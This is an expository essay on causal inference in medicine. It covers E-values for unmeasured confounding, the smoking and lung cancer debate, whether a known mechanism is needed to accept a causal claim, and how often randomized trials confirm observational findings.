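When k and g are both 9, B is only 4.8. A factor that just met both of Cornfield's limits would therefore leave smokers with at least about 1.9 times the risk of nonsmokers (9/4.8). Ding and VanderWeele proved that this bound holds for hidden causes with any number of levels and for several hidden causes together. It also holds when smoking has a real effect that the hidden cause makes larger or smaller.

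VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned the bound into a single number, the *E-value*. Setting k and g both equal to E, and requiring B to equal the observed ratio, gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR. The solution is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden common cause would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away the whole correlation, after accounting for the variables already adjusted for. If its association with one is weaker than that, its association with the other must be stronger. The E-value is 17.5 (9 + √72) for a risk ratio of 9, and 2.15 (1.4 + √0.56) for a risk ratio of 1.4. For ratios below 1, the calculation uses the inverse, so 0.5 counts as 2.

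The table applies the formula to the American cohort, three correlations with breastfeeding that VanderWeele and Ding discuss, and the European study of Parkinson's disease. The last column uses the end of the 95% confidence interval closer to 1. It shows how strong a hidden cause would have to be for the data to be compatible with no effect.

| Correlation | Ratio | E-value | E-value for the interval |
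|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung cancer | 10.73 | 20.95 | 15.52 |
| Formula feeding and infant deaths from respiratory infection | 3.9 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Current smoking and Parkinson's | 0.49 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Breastfeeding and the mother's ovarian cancer | 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Passive smoking and Parkinson's | 0.70 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia | 0.80 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Chance is a less likely explanation for the leukaemia result (p < 0.001) than for the ovarian cancer result (p = 0.006), but a hidden cause could explain the leukaemia result more easily because the correlation is weaker. More data can make a p-value arbitrarily small without raising the E-value of the estimate. The passive smoking result, which the European team thought had ruled out an unmeasured common cause, looks especially fragile. A hidden cause associated with both passive smoking and the outcome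 by a ratio of 1.1 each would be enough to make the result compatible with no effect.

### What the E-value leaves out

The E-value covers only confounding. VanderWeele and Ding acknowledge that a study with a high E-value may still be wrong because of selection bias, measurement error or selective reporting. The E-value of 3.5 for smoking and Parkinson's also does not show whether people in the early stages of the disease find it easier to quit.

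A more basic complaint is that the E-value is just the risk ratio in another form, with no information about which hidden causes exist or how strong they are likely to be. According to *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies*, calculating E-values automatically may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. In a later review of 87 papers that reported E-values, few concluded that confounding threatened their results. Kaufman (2020) replied that the usual practice is worse, since most epidemiologists treat their data as if they came from a randomized trial once they have adjusted for the variables they measured.

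VanderWeele and Ding decline to say how large an E-value must be to be reassuring. They note that in medicine and social science, factors that double or triple a risk are not particularly common, and factors that do this for both the exposure and the outcome are presumably rarer. They also suggest repeating the calculation for variables the study did measure, to get an idea of how strong confounders in that field tend to be. This seems the most useful way to read an E-value. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) calculates the probability that confounding exceeds the threshold for explaining away the correlation. That is closer to what a reader wants to know, but it requires an assumption about how strong hidden causes usually are, which researchers usually don't know.

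The E-value can also make a correlation look easier to explain away than it is, because it assumes the worst case, in which everyone exposed has the hidden factor. Suppose instead that 10% of exposed people have a factor that is 2.15 times as common among them as among unexposed people and multiplies the risk by 2.15. Those strengths match the E-value for a risk ratio of 1.4, but by Cornfield's formula the factor would produce a ratio of only 1.06. VanderWeele and Ding acknowledge that a hidden cause as strong as the E-value could explain a correlation but would not necessarily do so.

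However, many weak confounders can add up, as the critics also argue. Suppose that 30% of exposed people and 20% of others have some factor that multiplies the risk by 1.5. Alone, this factor would produce a risk ratio of 1.05. Eight independent factors of this kind, all acting in the same direction, would produce a ratio of 1.43, enough to explain an observed 1.4. It would take fifty of them to produce a ratio of 9.

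Ding and VanderWeele's theorem allows for this, because it treats several confounders as one. The combination of all eight factors is about 26 times as common among the exposed, and people with all eight have about 26 times the risk of people with none, so the set easily exceeds the threshold of 2.15. But a reader who can't think of a single factor with a ratio of at least 2.15 may be wrongly reassured. The danger is greatest for weak correlations in fields where everything is slightly related to everything else, as in Meehl's questionnaires.

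### What else counted against Fisher

To judge how likely a hidden common cause is, we need evidence that would look different if the correlation reflected a real effect. In the smoking case, several kinds of this evidence accumulated.

Doll and Hill estimated, on assumptions they called speculative, that people smoking about 20 cigarettes a day had 26 times the risk of non-smokers, and those smoking about 35 had 49 times the risk. A gene could produce such a gradient, but Cornfield's condition applies at each level of smoking. To explain the higher figure, the gene would have to be at least 49 times as common among the heavy smokers as among non-smokers, and its frequency would have to rise roughly in step with the number of cigarettes smoked.

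In the American cohort, men who had quit smoking had a lower death rate from lung cancer than those who kept smoking. Quitting doesn't change anyone's genes, so Fisher's hypothesis could explain this only if the people who manage to quit are genetically less prone to cancer.

The rise in lung cancer is also hard to attribute to genes, because a population's genetic makeup hardly changes in 25 years. Fisher attributed the rise to better diagnosis and the growth of cities. He also pointed out that smoking had spread faster among women while lung cancer was rising faster among men. Doll and Hill had already largely answered both points. Lung cancer had increased as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities. Most women old enough to get lung cancer had either never smoked or only recently started, so the effect of their smoking would not yet have shown.

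Fisher had proposed inhaling as a test of the theory that smoke causes lung cancer by reaching the lungs. If smokers who inhaled had the same risk of the disease as those who didn't, or a lower one, the theory would have to be abandoned. Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006), in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, studied the evidence available to the committee that advised the US Surgeon General in 1964. Doll and Hill's odd result had not held up, since in almost every study with adequate data the risk rose with inhaling, as well as with the amount and duration of smoking.

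Identical twins who differ in smoking provide a more direct test. If genotype explained the whole correlation, the twin who smoked would be no more likely to get lung cancer than the twin who didn't. Friberg, Kaij and colleagues (1959), in *Smoking Habits of Monozygotic and Dizygotic Twins*, began recording twins' smoking habits for this purpose. Because lung cancer is rare, such a study needs many pairs and a long follow-up. According to the statistics blog StatsChat (2013), studies of twins and of measured genotypes eventually showed that genetic differences contribute too little to lung cancer to explain the correlation.

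Korteweg (1956) argued in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations* that the longer attempts to clear smoking failed, the less likely it became that some unknown factor was mainly to blame. That is reasonable if people are actually looking for one. Fisher complained that they weren't, and he had a point about inhaling and genetics.

### A verdict without a mechanism

Health authorities concluded that smoking caused lung cancer before the twin evidence was available. In 1959 the US Surgeon General declared smoking the principal cause of the rise in lung cancer, and the 1964 committee agreed that it was a cause. Neither knew how smoke produced the disease. The committee had ten experiments in which researchers applied tobacco tar to the lungs or windpipes of animals, but the results were negative or unclear. It also had autopsies in which heavier smokers had more abnormal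 cells in the lining of their airways, which pathologists took for an early stage of cancer. The autopsies suggested where the damage happened, but not which substance caused it.

A known mechanism supports a causal claim directly, by showing how the cause could produce the effect. A strong correlation supports it by making rival explanations less plausible, which is one reason Hill later included strength among his considerations for judging causation. A hidden factor with a ratio of 17.5 on each side would probably be conspicuous, so failing to find one is evidence that none exists. But a factor with a ratio of 2.15 on each side could easily go unnoticed, so a correlation of 1.4 needs much more support from other evidence.

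The 1964 committee's verdicts fit this pattern. Parascandola and colleagues pooled the case-control studies the committee had used and got odds ratios of 5.43 for lung cancer and 4.52 for cancer of the larynx. The committee attributed both cancers to smoking. It did not call smoking a cause of cancers of the oesophagus and bladder, for which the ratios were 2.38 and 2.28. Later research has clearly linked both of these to smoking, so a weak correlation can also be causal, though it is weaker evidence against other explanations.

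A strong correlation also can't replace everything a mechanism would provide. In 1950, the only cancer-causing substance anyone had found in tobacco smoke was arsenic, and Doll and Hill thought it might come from insecticides sprayed on the crop. If that had been the whole explanation, growers could have made cigarettes much safer by changing the spray. But smokers would have had the same ninefold risk whether the cause was arsenic or something else in the smoke, so the size of the risk couldn't show whether changing the spray would help.

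## Must a mechanism be known before a causal claim is accepted?

Health authorities blamed cigarettes for lung cancer before anyone could explain how smoke produces a tumour. Some philosophers of medicine think that accepting a causal claim like this normally requires a mechanism as well as a correlation, however strong and carefully adjusted the correlation is. Critics reply that waiting for mechanisms has led to deaths. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because "requiring a mechanism" can mean requiring knowledge of how a cause works, or only good reason to think that it works somehow.

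### The Russo–Williamson thesis

The debate took its present form when Russo and Williamson (2007) argued, in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, that causal claims in the health sciences rest on evidence of physical mechanisms as well as evidence of correlation. Williamson (2019) states the thesis more precisely in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*. To establish a causal claim in medicine, one normally has to establish both that the supposed cause and effect are appropriately correlated and that some mechanism explains the effect in terms of the cause and can account for the correlation.

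Researchers have "established" a claim when they are entitled to use it as evidence in judging other claims, which requires confidence both that it is true and that later findings will not overturn it. They can still be wrong, as in Williamson's example of the belief that stress is the main cause of stomach ulcers. Acting on a claim as a precaution requires less. "Appropriately correlated" requires the correlation to remain when researchers hold fixed every factor that, given what they know, might plausibly be a confounder. "Normally" allows for exceptions such as harm from *not* treating a patient, where no physical process runs from the missing treatment to the harm.

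Williamson lists thirteen ways a correlation between A and B can arise, including chance, reverse causation, overlapping definitions and doctors examining the exposed group more closely. Only one of the thirteen is that A causes B. Good studies eliminate most of the others, but an unsuspected common cause may remain, so establishing the correlation is not enough to establish causation. Williamson also argues that if A causes B, a mechanism must link them, so anyone who establishes the causal claim has to establish that a mechanism exists.

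The last step shows only that someone who accepts that A causes B is committed to there being some mechanism. They may not need separate evidence of it first. Proof that a letter posted in Lima reached Oslo is also proof that it travelled by some route, even if nobody has looked into the route.

Williamson largely accepts this. Suppose that many independent, high-quality studies agree on a large effect, that researchers have ruled out the non-causal explanations, and that nothing else they know counts against a mechanism. Then, by elimination, some mechanism must exist. The thesis still requires researchers to establish both a correlation and the existence of a mechanism, but they can sometimes establish both from one kind of study. Williamson adds that studies very rarely meet all these conditions, and offers only one possible case from the evaluations of the World Health Organization's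 International Agency for Research on Cancer, the mists given off by strong acids.

In the usual, messier case, separate evidence about mechanisms can decide the verdict. The agency's review of mobile phones included a large international study in which the heaviest users had more of certain cancers, and a large Swedish study with similar results. But the evidence for any mechanism was weak, so the agency considered chance or bias the most likely explanation and did not conclude that phones cause cancer. Evidence about mechanisms had the opposite effect in the case of aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbal medicines. In 2002 the agency had evidence that herbs containing the acid cause cancer in people, but it found the human evidence on the acid itself too limited. When it reviewed the acid again some years later, there was little new human evidence on the acid itself, but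 laboratory work had explained much of the mechanism. The acid binds to DNA and causes an unusual pattern of mutations, which researchers had found in patients' tumours. The agency then concluded that the acid causes cancer. A confounder could easily make users of a herbal medicine more prone to cancer, but it is hard to see how one would produce the pattern of mutations that the acid causes.

Williamson and Yafeng Shan have since extended the thesis to other fields, including the social sciences, under the name *Evidential Pluralism*. It combines the claim about what researchers have to establish with advice on how to establish it. The advice is to assess a causal claim by looking at both studies of whether A and B are correlated and studies of the mechanism that might link them, and to judge the quality of each. In medicine the programme is called EBM+, after evidence-based medicine. One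 can accept the advice and reject the thesis, since evidence about mechanisms can be valuable without being necessary.

### Knowing that there is a mechanism

Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, argues that the thesis is ambiguous, and that it is right on some weaker readings but wrong on the stronger ones. "Mechanistic evidence" can mean a type of study, such as work on cells or animals, or it can mean evidence of a mechanism from any type of study, including a randomized trial. Illari also asks which mechanism researchers need evidence of, and how much of it they need.

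Doctors prescribed aspirin for generations before pharmacologists worked out in the 1970s how it relieves pain. They had excellent reason to think some mechanism existed, because people felt better soon after taking the drug. If a causal claim requires the details of the mechanism, nobody had established that aspirin relieves pain until the 1970s, which is absurd. The claim was secure long before then if it requires only that some mechanism exists. Likewise, not knowing how smoking might protect against Parkinson's disease is different from not knowing whether it does.

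Williamson says explicitly that the thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of how it works. This answers many of the counterexamples in Howick (2011), *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*. They include aspirin, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation, which suppresses the tremor of advanced Parkinson's by a mechanism that researchers have not established. But Howick has a good reply. A trial can be evidence of a mechanism only if we assume that every effect has one, and on that assumption any trial good enough to show the effect automatically meets the extra requirement, which therefore adds nothing.

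The term "mechanistic evidence" is also ambiguous, which causes trouble in practice. *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* distinguishes evidence *for* a mechanism from evidence *from* one. Abnormal cells found in a smoker's airways at autopsy are evidence for a mechanism. A pharmacologist who predicts that a new drug will prevent strokes because it lowers blood pressure is arguing from one. Williamson mostly means evidence for a mechanism, while Howick mostly means predictions from one, which are far riskier.

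### The black box

In 1981 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto reported to the US government that careful analysis of who gets cancer could identify many of its environmental causes, whether or not anyone knew how they acted in the body. Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, calls this view the *black box stance*. The opposite view, the *mechanistic stance*, is that identifying the mechanism is both necessary and sufficient for inferring a cause. Broadbent doubts that any working epidemiologist holds either view in its pure form, but finds traces of both in their writing.

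Most of Broadbent's arguments are against requiring a known mechanism before accepting a causal claim. People often know that one thing causes another without knowing how. Turks knew for centuries that adding water turns raki, a clear aniseed spirit, cloudy, and it would be silly to say that they only suspected it until a chemist explained why. Researchers also usually look for a mechanism because they already have good evidence of a causal link, so requiring the mechanism first reverses the usual order.

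Broadbent's most general argument is that requiring a known mechanism leads to a regress. A mechanism is itself made of causal links, so if every causal claim needs a known mechanism, each link needs one too, and so does each link within that mechanism. The search either never ends or ends at links with no known mechanism, and either way no causal claim would ever be justified. This seems decisive against requiring the details at every level. It doesn't refute the weaker requirement that some mechanism exist, if evidence such as a trial can show that one does.

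The demand for a known mechanism also favours existing beliefs, because only mechanisms that are already known can satisfy it. Doctors who think they understand a disease will therefore tend to dismiss evidence that doesn't fit. Broadbent gives the example of stomach ulcers. Doctors had correctly worked out how acid damages the stomach lining, but this didn't help them discover that in many patients a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was causing the excess acid and could be removed with antibiotics. Many doubted the idea at first because they thought no bacterium could survive in the stomach.

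Broadbent only partly sides with the black-box view. In Broadbent's view, a statement like "smoking causes lung cancer" *means* that some mechanism connects the two, and finding it is a proper aim of research, partly because knowing the mechanism makes it safer to generalize. But Broadbent denies that the mechanism must be found before the statement is accepted. This is very close to Williamson's thesis about existence, although they differ over how much evidence beyond the statistics is needed to support the claim that a mechanism exists.

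### Trials above mechanisms

Evidence-based medicine, the movement behind most modern treatment guidelines, ranks evidence by how much doctors should trust it. Clinical studies, especially randomized trials, rank highest. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine puts reasoning from mechanisms on its lowest level, and a teaching pyramid from the State University of New York puts animal and test-tube research below opinion.

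Mechanistic reasoning ranks low as evidence because it has a bad record. Doctors have bled patients, put babies to sleep on their stomachs and prescribed rest for all sorts of conditions, for reasons that made biological sense to them. Howick attributes such failures to the difficulty of identifying the body's mechanisms completely, and to the fact that even a well-understood mechanism may respond unexpectedly when a doctor interferes with it. One review found 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Sildenafil, later sold as Viagra, was a disappointing treatment for high blood pressure.

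Small doubts about each step in a mechanism add up quickly. If a chain of reasoning from a drug to a longer life has five links, and a doctor is 90% sure of each one, independently of the others, the probability that all five hold is only 59%. Even if they all hold, the drug may also act by some other route that cancels the benefit. Illari (2016), in *Who's afraid of mechanisms?*, calls this masking, and wants a correlation to guard against it and a mechanism to guard against hidden common causes.

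Howick nevertheless thinks the ranking goes too far. Reasoning from mechanisms deserves trust when there are no obvious gaps in the chain, when researchers have checked how each part behaves under treatment, and when the argument allows for chance and for competing effects. Howick's example is a large goitre, a swollen thyroid gland that presses on the windpipe. Radiotherapy shrinks goitres, and a smaller obstruction lets more air through, so radiotherapy should help these patients breathe. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that it did. Howick questions whether the trial was needed, and concludes that either kind of evidence can be enough by itself. The example doesn't quite show this, because clinical studies had already established that radiotherapy shrinks goitres without serious harm, and only the last and simplest step, from a smaller goitre to easier breathing, relied on the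 mechanism.

Williamson argues that doctors can be right to reject a trial's result because of what they know about mechanisms. He discusses a study from 2000 in which Leonard Leibovici randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996, and had someone say a prayer for one of the groups. That group turned out to have had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays, although these had ended years before the prayer. Leibovici meant the study as a provocation. Williamson argues that under a strict ranking of trials above mechanistic evidence, doctors would have to believe the result, and that they are right not to, because established science leaves no room for a mechanism that works backwards in time. Howick would reject the result by ordinary statistical standards, because the groups had similar death rates, it is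 unclear whether Leibovici chose fever and hospital stay as outcomes in advance, and the differences in both were tiny.

Howick's criticisms are fair, but I doubt they are why anyone disbelieves the study. Bayes' theorem gives a simpler reason. If a positive result is 16 times as likely when a treatment works as when it doesn't, it raises a 50% probability that the treatment works to 94%, but it raises a probability of one in a million to only about one in 60,000. What we know about mechanisms affects the starting probability, so it can outweigh a trial without being a separate requirement, and enough trials can outweigh it in turn.

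### Childbed fever in Vienna

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics side by side. Medical students trained in the first and midwives in the second, and the day on which a woman arrived largely decided which one she entered. Childbed fever, an infection that follows delivery, killed far more women in the first. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician there, published the figures in 1861:

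| Years | First clinic (students) | Second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–1846 | 1,989 deaths in 20,042 births (9.9%) | 691 deaths in 17,791 births (3.9%) |
| 1848 | 45 deaths in 3,556 births (1.3%) | 43 deaths in 3,219 births (1.3%) |

In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the bodies of women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that students, who did autopsies while midwives did not, were carrying matter on their hands from corpses to the women. In May he made the students wash their hands in a chlorine solution, which he chose because it removed the smell. The death rate in the first clinic fell from 18.3% in April to 2.4% in June and 1.2% in July.

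This is strong evidence even by modern standards. Admission by day of the week comes close to random assignment, so the women in the two clinics should have been much alike. Death rates fluctuated, and Semmelweis acted just after a very bad month, so some fall was likely anyway. But chance is a poor explanation for a whole year at 1.3%, since the first clinic's lowest annual death rate between 1841 and 1846 was 6.9%.

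Many doctors still rejected the claim. According to Broadbent, the main reason they gave was that they could see no plausible mechanism. The leading theory attributed the disease to miasma, or bad air, and no accepted theory explained how a trace of invisible matter could kill a healthy woman. Miasma offered a mechanism, though it could hardly explain why two neighbouring clinics differed so much. Semmelweis also didn't publish a full account until 1861, and his explanation made doctors responsible for their patients' deaths.

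Russo and Williamson cite the episode in support of their thesis, because doctors accepted the claim only once germ theory supplied a mechanism. Broadbent asks whether the thesis is a description or a recommendation. It may be true as a description, but then it shows only what the doctors did. If it is a recommendation, it implies that we would still be right to dismiss handwashing if germ theory had never come along, however many lives handwashing had saved. Howick likewise concludes that many mothers would have lived if doctors had acted on the figures.

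A better reading for a defender of the thesis is that Semmelweis did have evidence that some mechanism existed, namely Kolletschka's autopsy and the effect of the chlorine. He was wrong about the details, because he thought that decaying matter broke down the blood, whereas the usual cause is a bacterium. Broadbent objects that a false theory can't help justify Semmelweis's conclusion today. But the theory was only partly false. The students' hands did carry something harmful, and Semmelweis based his remedy on that part of the theory. On this reading, he had met the requirement by 1848, and his colleagues were wrong to ask for more.

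### The heart drugs that killed

In the 1980s doctors had what looked like a convincing mechanism for preventing sudden death after a heart attack. Survivors whose hearts produce frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and certain drugs suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also saved lives. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients. The drugs suppressed the extra beats as intended in 1,727 of them, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo.

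After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The fuller count in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) was worse:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
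| Not the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% with treatment and 3.5% without, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early, after *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* found too many heart deaths in the first two weeks. Howick cites an estimate that drugs of this kind killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War.

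Defenders of the ranking take CAST as their model case of a trial correcting a plausible story. Williamson can accept it too, since under the thesis a mechanism cannot establish a causal claim without a correlation between the treatment and the outcome. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, and extra beats were correlated with sudden death, but nobody had shown that the beats *caused* the deaths. A damaged heart might instead cause both. The supposed mechanism therefore depended on a correlation of unknown origin, and on the assumption that the drugs did nothing else that mattered.

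CAST also led to the causal claim that these drugs kill patients like those in the trial. Doctors accepted it at once, although the 1991 report described the mechanisms behind the extra deaths as unknown. No one in the philosophical debate thinks they should have waited until the mechanisms were known.

### Why Hill would not demand plausibility

Austin Bradford Hill, Doll's partner in the 1950 study of smoking, had thought about this problem long before the philosophers. Hill (1965), in *The environment and disease*, proposed nine "viewpoints" from which to consider whether a correlation is causal:

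- strength: how large the correlation is
- consistency: whether different people find it in different places and by different methods
- specificity: whether the exposure goes with a particular disease in a particular group
- temporality: whether the exposure comes first
- biological gradient: whether more exposure goes with more disease
- plausibility: whether known biology suggests a mechanism
- coherence: whether a causal reading fits the known facts about the disease
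- experiment: whether removing the exposure reduces the disease
- analogy: whether something similar is known to have a similar effect

Williamson counts Hill as a forerunner, because some of Hill's nine viewpoints concern correlation and others concern mechanisms. But Hill did not regard any of the nine as indispensable, and he said researchers cannot demand plausibility in particular, because what seems plausible depends on the biology of the day. When Percivall Pott noticed in the eighteenth century that chimney sweeps got an unusual amount of cancer, nothing then known could explain it. A nineteenth-century essayist gave as an example of an absurd inference a ship's passenger who blames typhus on the vermin of the sick, although lice do carry typhus.

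Hill's argument also counts against Donald Gillies's proposed compromise, which requires only a *plausible* mechanism, one that background knowledge supports even if nobody has tested it. The claim that smoking causes cancer easily meets this requirement, since smoke carries many chemicals into the lungs and scientists already knew that some chemicals cause cancer. Semmelweis's claim would probably have failed, because the background knowledge of 1847 was wrong.

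Hill treated coherence separately and thought that a causal reading should not seriously conflict with well-known facts about the disease. Such a conflict is evidence against the claim, whereas having no idea how a cause might work is a gap in knowledge. Semmelweis's colleagues did not know how his proposed cause might work, but it conflicted only with a poorly supported theory that they mistook for solid fact. An effect of the prayer in Leibovici's study would conflict with nearly everything known about cause and effect.

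### Which disagreements would change a decision?

Much of the dispute is about the word "established". Williamson and Howick agree that good trials can show that a drug works when nobody knows how. Williamson says the trials also establish that a mechanism exists, while Howick says no mechanism was needed. A doctor would write the same prescription either way. Because Williamson allows precautions on weaker evidence, it also makes little difference to whether a government should have warned people about smoking in 1964 if the danger was "established" by then. The same goes for hand-washing in Vienna, which cost almost nothing.

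Disagreement over whether to hold a trial at all does affect what people should do. In a treatment called ECMO, a machine outside the body supplies oxygen to the blood of newborn babies whose lungs are too immature to do so. Early studies without randomization suggested that ECMO raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood in detail how it worked. Researchers still carried out at least five randomized trials, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson, following the philosopher John Worrall, thinks the earlier evidence was sufficient, though it would not be under a strict ranking of evidence. Doctors had already seen many more babies survive with ECMO, whereas before CAST they had seen only a reduction in extra heartbeats, so CAST may support the strict ranking less than it seems to.

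Another question is how broadly a verdict should apply when a trial would be unethical. Studies of patients had already provided evidence against herbs containing aristolochic acid, but they could not show that the acid was the harmful ingredient. A regulator who considered only such studies could have acted against those herbs, but would have had a weak case against the acid in any other product. With laboratory evidence as well, the regulator could have acted against the acid itself.

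How much a missing mechanism counts against a causal claim should depend on how likely researchers would be to have found the mechanism if it existed. If they have searched hard in a well-understood area and found nothing, their failure counts against the claim. In 1847 nobody knew enough about infection to search properly, so the lack of a known mechanism was hardly evidence at all.

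## How often do experiments confirm observational correlations, and when is it reasonable to act first?

For many medical questions, researchers have both observational studies and randomized trials, so they can check how often the trials confirm the correlations. A randomized trial guards against common causes that nobody has thought of, because chance decides who gets the treatment.

### Studies that copy a trial

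Observational studies should match experiments best when researchers design them to copy a particular trial. The researchers take the trial's rules for who could enter, which treatments were compared, when follow-up began and which outcomes counted, and apply them to insurance claims or medical records. They then adjust for recorded differences between the patients who got each treatment. Epidemiologists call this *target trial emulation*.

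Copying the trial's starting point prevents a common error unrelated to hidden common causes. Suppose a study compares kidney patients who began dialysis early with those who began late. Everyone in the late group survived until dialysis began, so if the study counts that wait as follow-up, late dialysis looks safer than it is. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, cite a Swedish study that avoided this error and found mortality ratios of 0.96 to 0.97, in agreement with the trial it copied. Conventional analyses that made the error reversed the association.

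Wang and colleagues collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials. The paired estimates had a correlation of 0.58, which rose to 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the emulation was closest to the trial. The emulations did not consistently overestimate or underestimate benefits. On average, their risk ratios were 0.97 times those of the trials, with a confidence interval that includes 1.

A correlation of 0.58 means that the emulations account for about a third of the variation in the trials' results (0.58² = 0.34). For the closest emulations, the share is about two thirds. Even perfect emulations would not reach 100%, because chance affects both studies in each pair. In 79% of pairs, the two estimates differed by no more than chance could explain, but only half of the pairs fully agreed on statistical significance. Some disagreement on significance is expected even between flawless studies. If a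 drug works and two such studies each have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

The result for close emulations is encouraging but may slightly overstate how well they agree with trials. An emulation counted as close if, among other things, patients did not start the treatment in hospital (where insurance claims often miss it) and the drug did not take long to work. This definition comes from an earlier project that emulated 32 trials. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* (Heyard, Held and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project's team devised the definition retrospectively and that 29 of the 106 pairs come from that project.

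Heyard and colleagues also found that three design differences explained nearly all the disagreement beyond chance in 29 of the project's pairs. If this held generally, researchers could tell in advance which emulations to trust. But the team chose the three from 1,024 possible combinations of ten features, and with so few pairs, some combination is likely to fit well even with precautions. In the larger collection, the best set of features Wang and colleagues found explained only about 10% of the variation in the differences.

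The researchers also nearly always knew the trial's result before they began. *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* (Köppe, Micheloud and colleagues, 2025) identifies only two exceptions among the earlier project's 29 emulations. Someone deciding whether to act on a correlation usually has no trial to copy. Wang and colleagues cite a review by Hemkens and colleagues of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came first. Those studies overstated the benefits, and the ratio for mortality was off by a factor of 1.31 on average. With an error that large, an observational ratio of 0.76 would correspond to no effect. The older studies did not set out to copy a trial, so cruder methods may explain part of the overstatement.

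### Why agreement on average is not enough

Bröckelmann, Balduzzi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating agreement between bodies of evidence*, compared whole bodies of research rather than single studies. They took 129 pairs from reviews in leading medical journals, each made up of the trials and the cohort studies on one question. For the 120 pairs with a yes-or-no outcome, such as death, they divided the trials' effect ratio by the cohort studies' effect ratio. The average result was 1.04 (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.11), so the two kinds of study agreed closely on average.

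An average near 1 can hide large errors in both directions. If cohort studies overestimated the risk ratio by a factor of 1.5 on half of all questions and underestimated it by the same factor on the other half, the average would still be near 1, even though the cohort studies were wrong on every question.

For a single question, the relevant figure is the prediction interval, the range in which the ratio for a new question should fall 95% of the time. It ran from 0.63 to 1.71. If cohort studies find a risk ratio of 0.80, trials could plausibly find anything from 0.50, a halving of the risk, to 1.37, an increase of over a third. Adding patients to the cohort studies would not narrow this range, because it already excludes chance errors in individual studies. The confidence interval is much narrower because it covers only the average ratio, which can be estimated well from 120 pairs.

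The cohort studies also tended to overestimate both benefits and harms. In the 79 pairs where they suggested a benefit, the trials' ratios were 1.18 times as high on average, so the benefit was smaller. In the other 41 pairs, where the cohort studies suggested harm or no effect, the trials' ratios were 0.81 times as high, so the harm was smaller too. Some of this shrinkage happens because the lowest estimates in any collection include those that chance pushed down. A promising result that someone reads about may be low for the same reason, so a cohort ratio of 0.80 is better read as about 0.94, with a range of 0.62 to 1.46.

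The spread also gives a rough value for the shared bias in the earlier model of repeated studies. A typical discrepancy between cohort studies and trials is a factor of about 1.3 in either direction. Many effects that medical researchers look for are no larger, so repeating cohort studies will often fail to settle whether they are real. Not all of the discrepancy is bias, because the trials and cohort studies often addressed somewhat different questions. Bröckelmann and colleagues rated only 2 of the 129 pairs as more or less identical in their patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes. The size of the discrepancy also seems to depend on the kind of treatment, with a prediction interval of 0.79 to 1.26 for surgery and other invasive procedures, but 0.48 to 2.24 for drugs.

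Counting only the significant differences between trials and observational studies can make their agreement look better than it is. Hong, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, found no significant difference in 79.7% of 74 comparisons, all about drugs. But in 43.2% of the comparisons one estimate was more than 1.43 times the other, and in 17.6% the two differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions. A large difference can fail to be significant when the trials are small. In one review of whether adding a second anti-clotting drug to aspirin prevents heart attacks, strokes and deaths, the trials gave a risk ratio of 0.43 and the observational studies 0.85. The trials' confidence interval ran from 0.17 to 1.11, which is so wide that few observational estimates could have differed significantly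 from the trial result.

### Vitamin D and mortality

Vitamin D is one of the clearer disagreements between cohort studies and trials in the collection. In 68 cohort studies, people with more vitamin D had 0.69 times the risk of dying during the study as people with less (confidence interval 0.65 to 0.75). In 22 trials, people who received vitamin D had 0.98 times the risk of those who did not (0.94 to 1.02). Dividing the second ratio by the first gives 1.42, which is well inside the prediction interval, so a gap this large is not unusual.

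The E-value of the cohort result is 2.26, and poor general health could plausibly be that strongly related to both low vitamin D and death. The skin makes most of the body's vitamin D in sunlight, so people too ill to go outside tend to have less of it. Dalamaga, Emfietzoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Vitamin D and Health Outcomes*, also list obesity, season and genetic differences among the factors that complicate the correlation.

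But the cohort studies and the trials may not have tested the same thing. The figures come from *Vitamin D and risk of cause specific death* (Chowdhury, Kunutsor and colleagues, 2014), which considered both vitamin D levels in the blood and supplements. If the cohort studies measured blood levels while the trials gave people supplements, the two ratios can differ without either being wrong. Bröckelmann and colleagues gave the pair their lowest grade for similarity.

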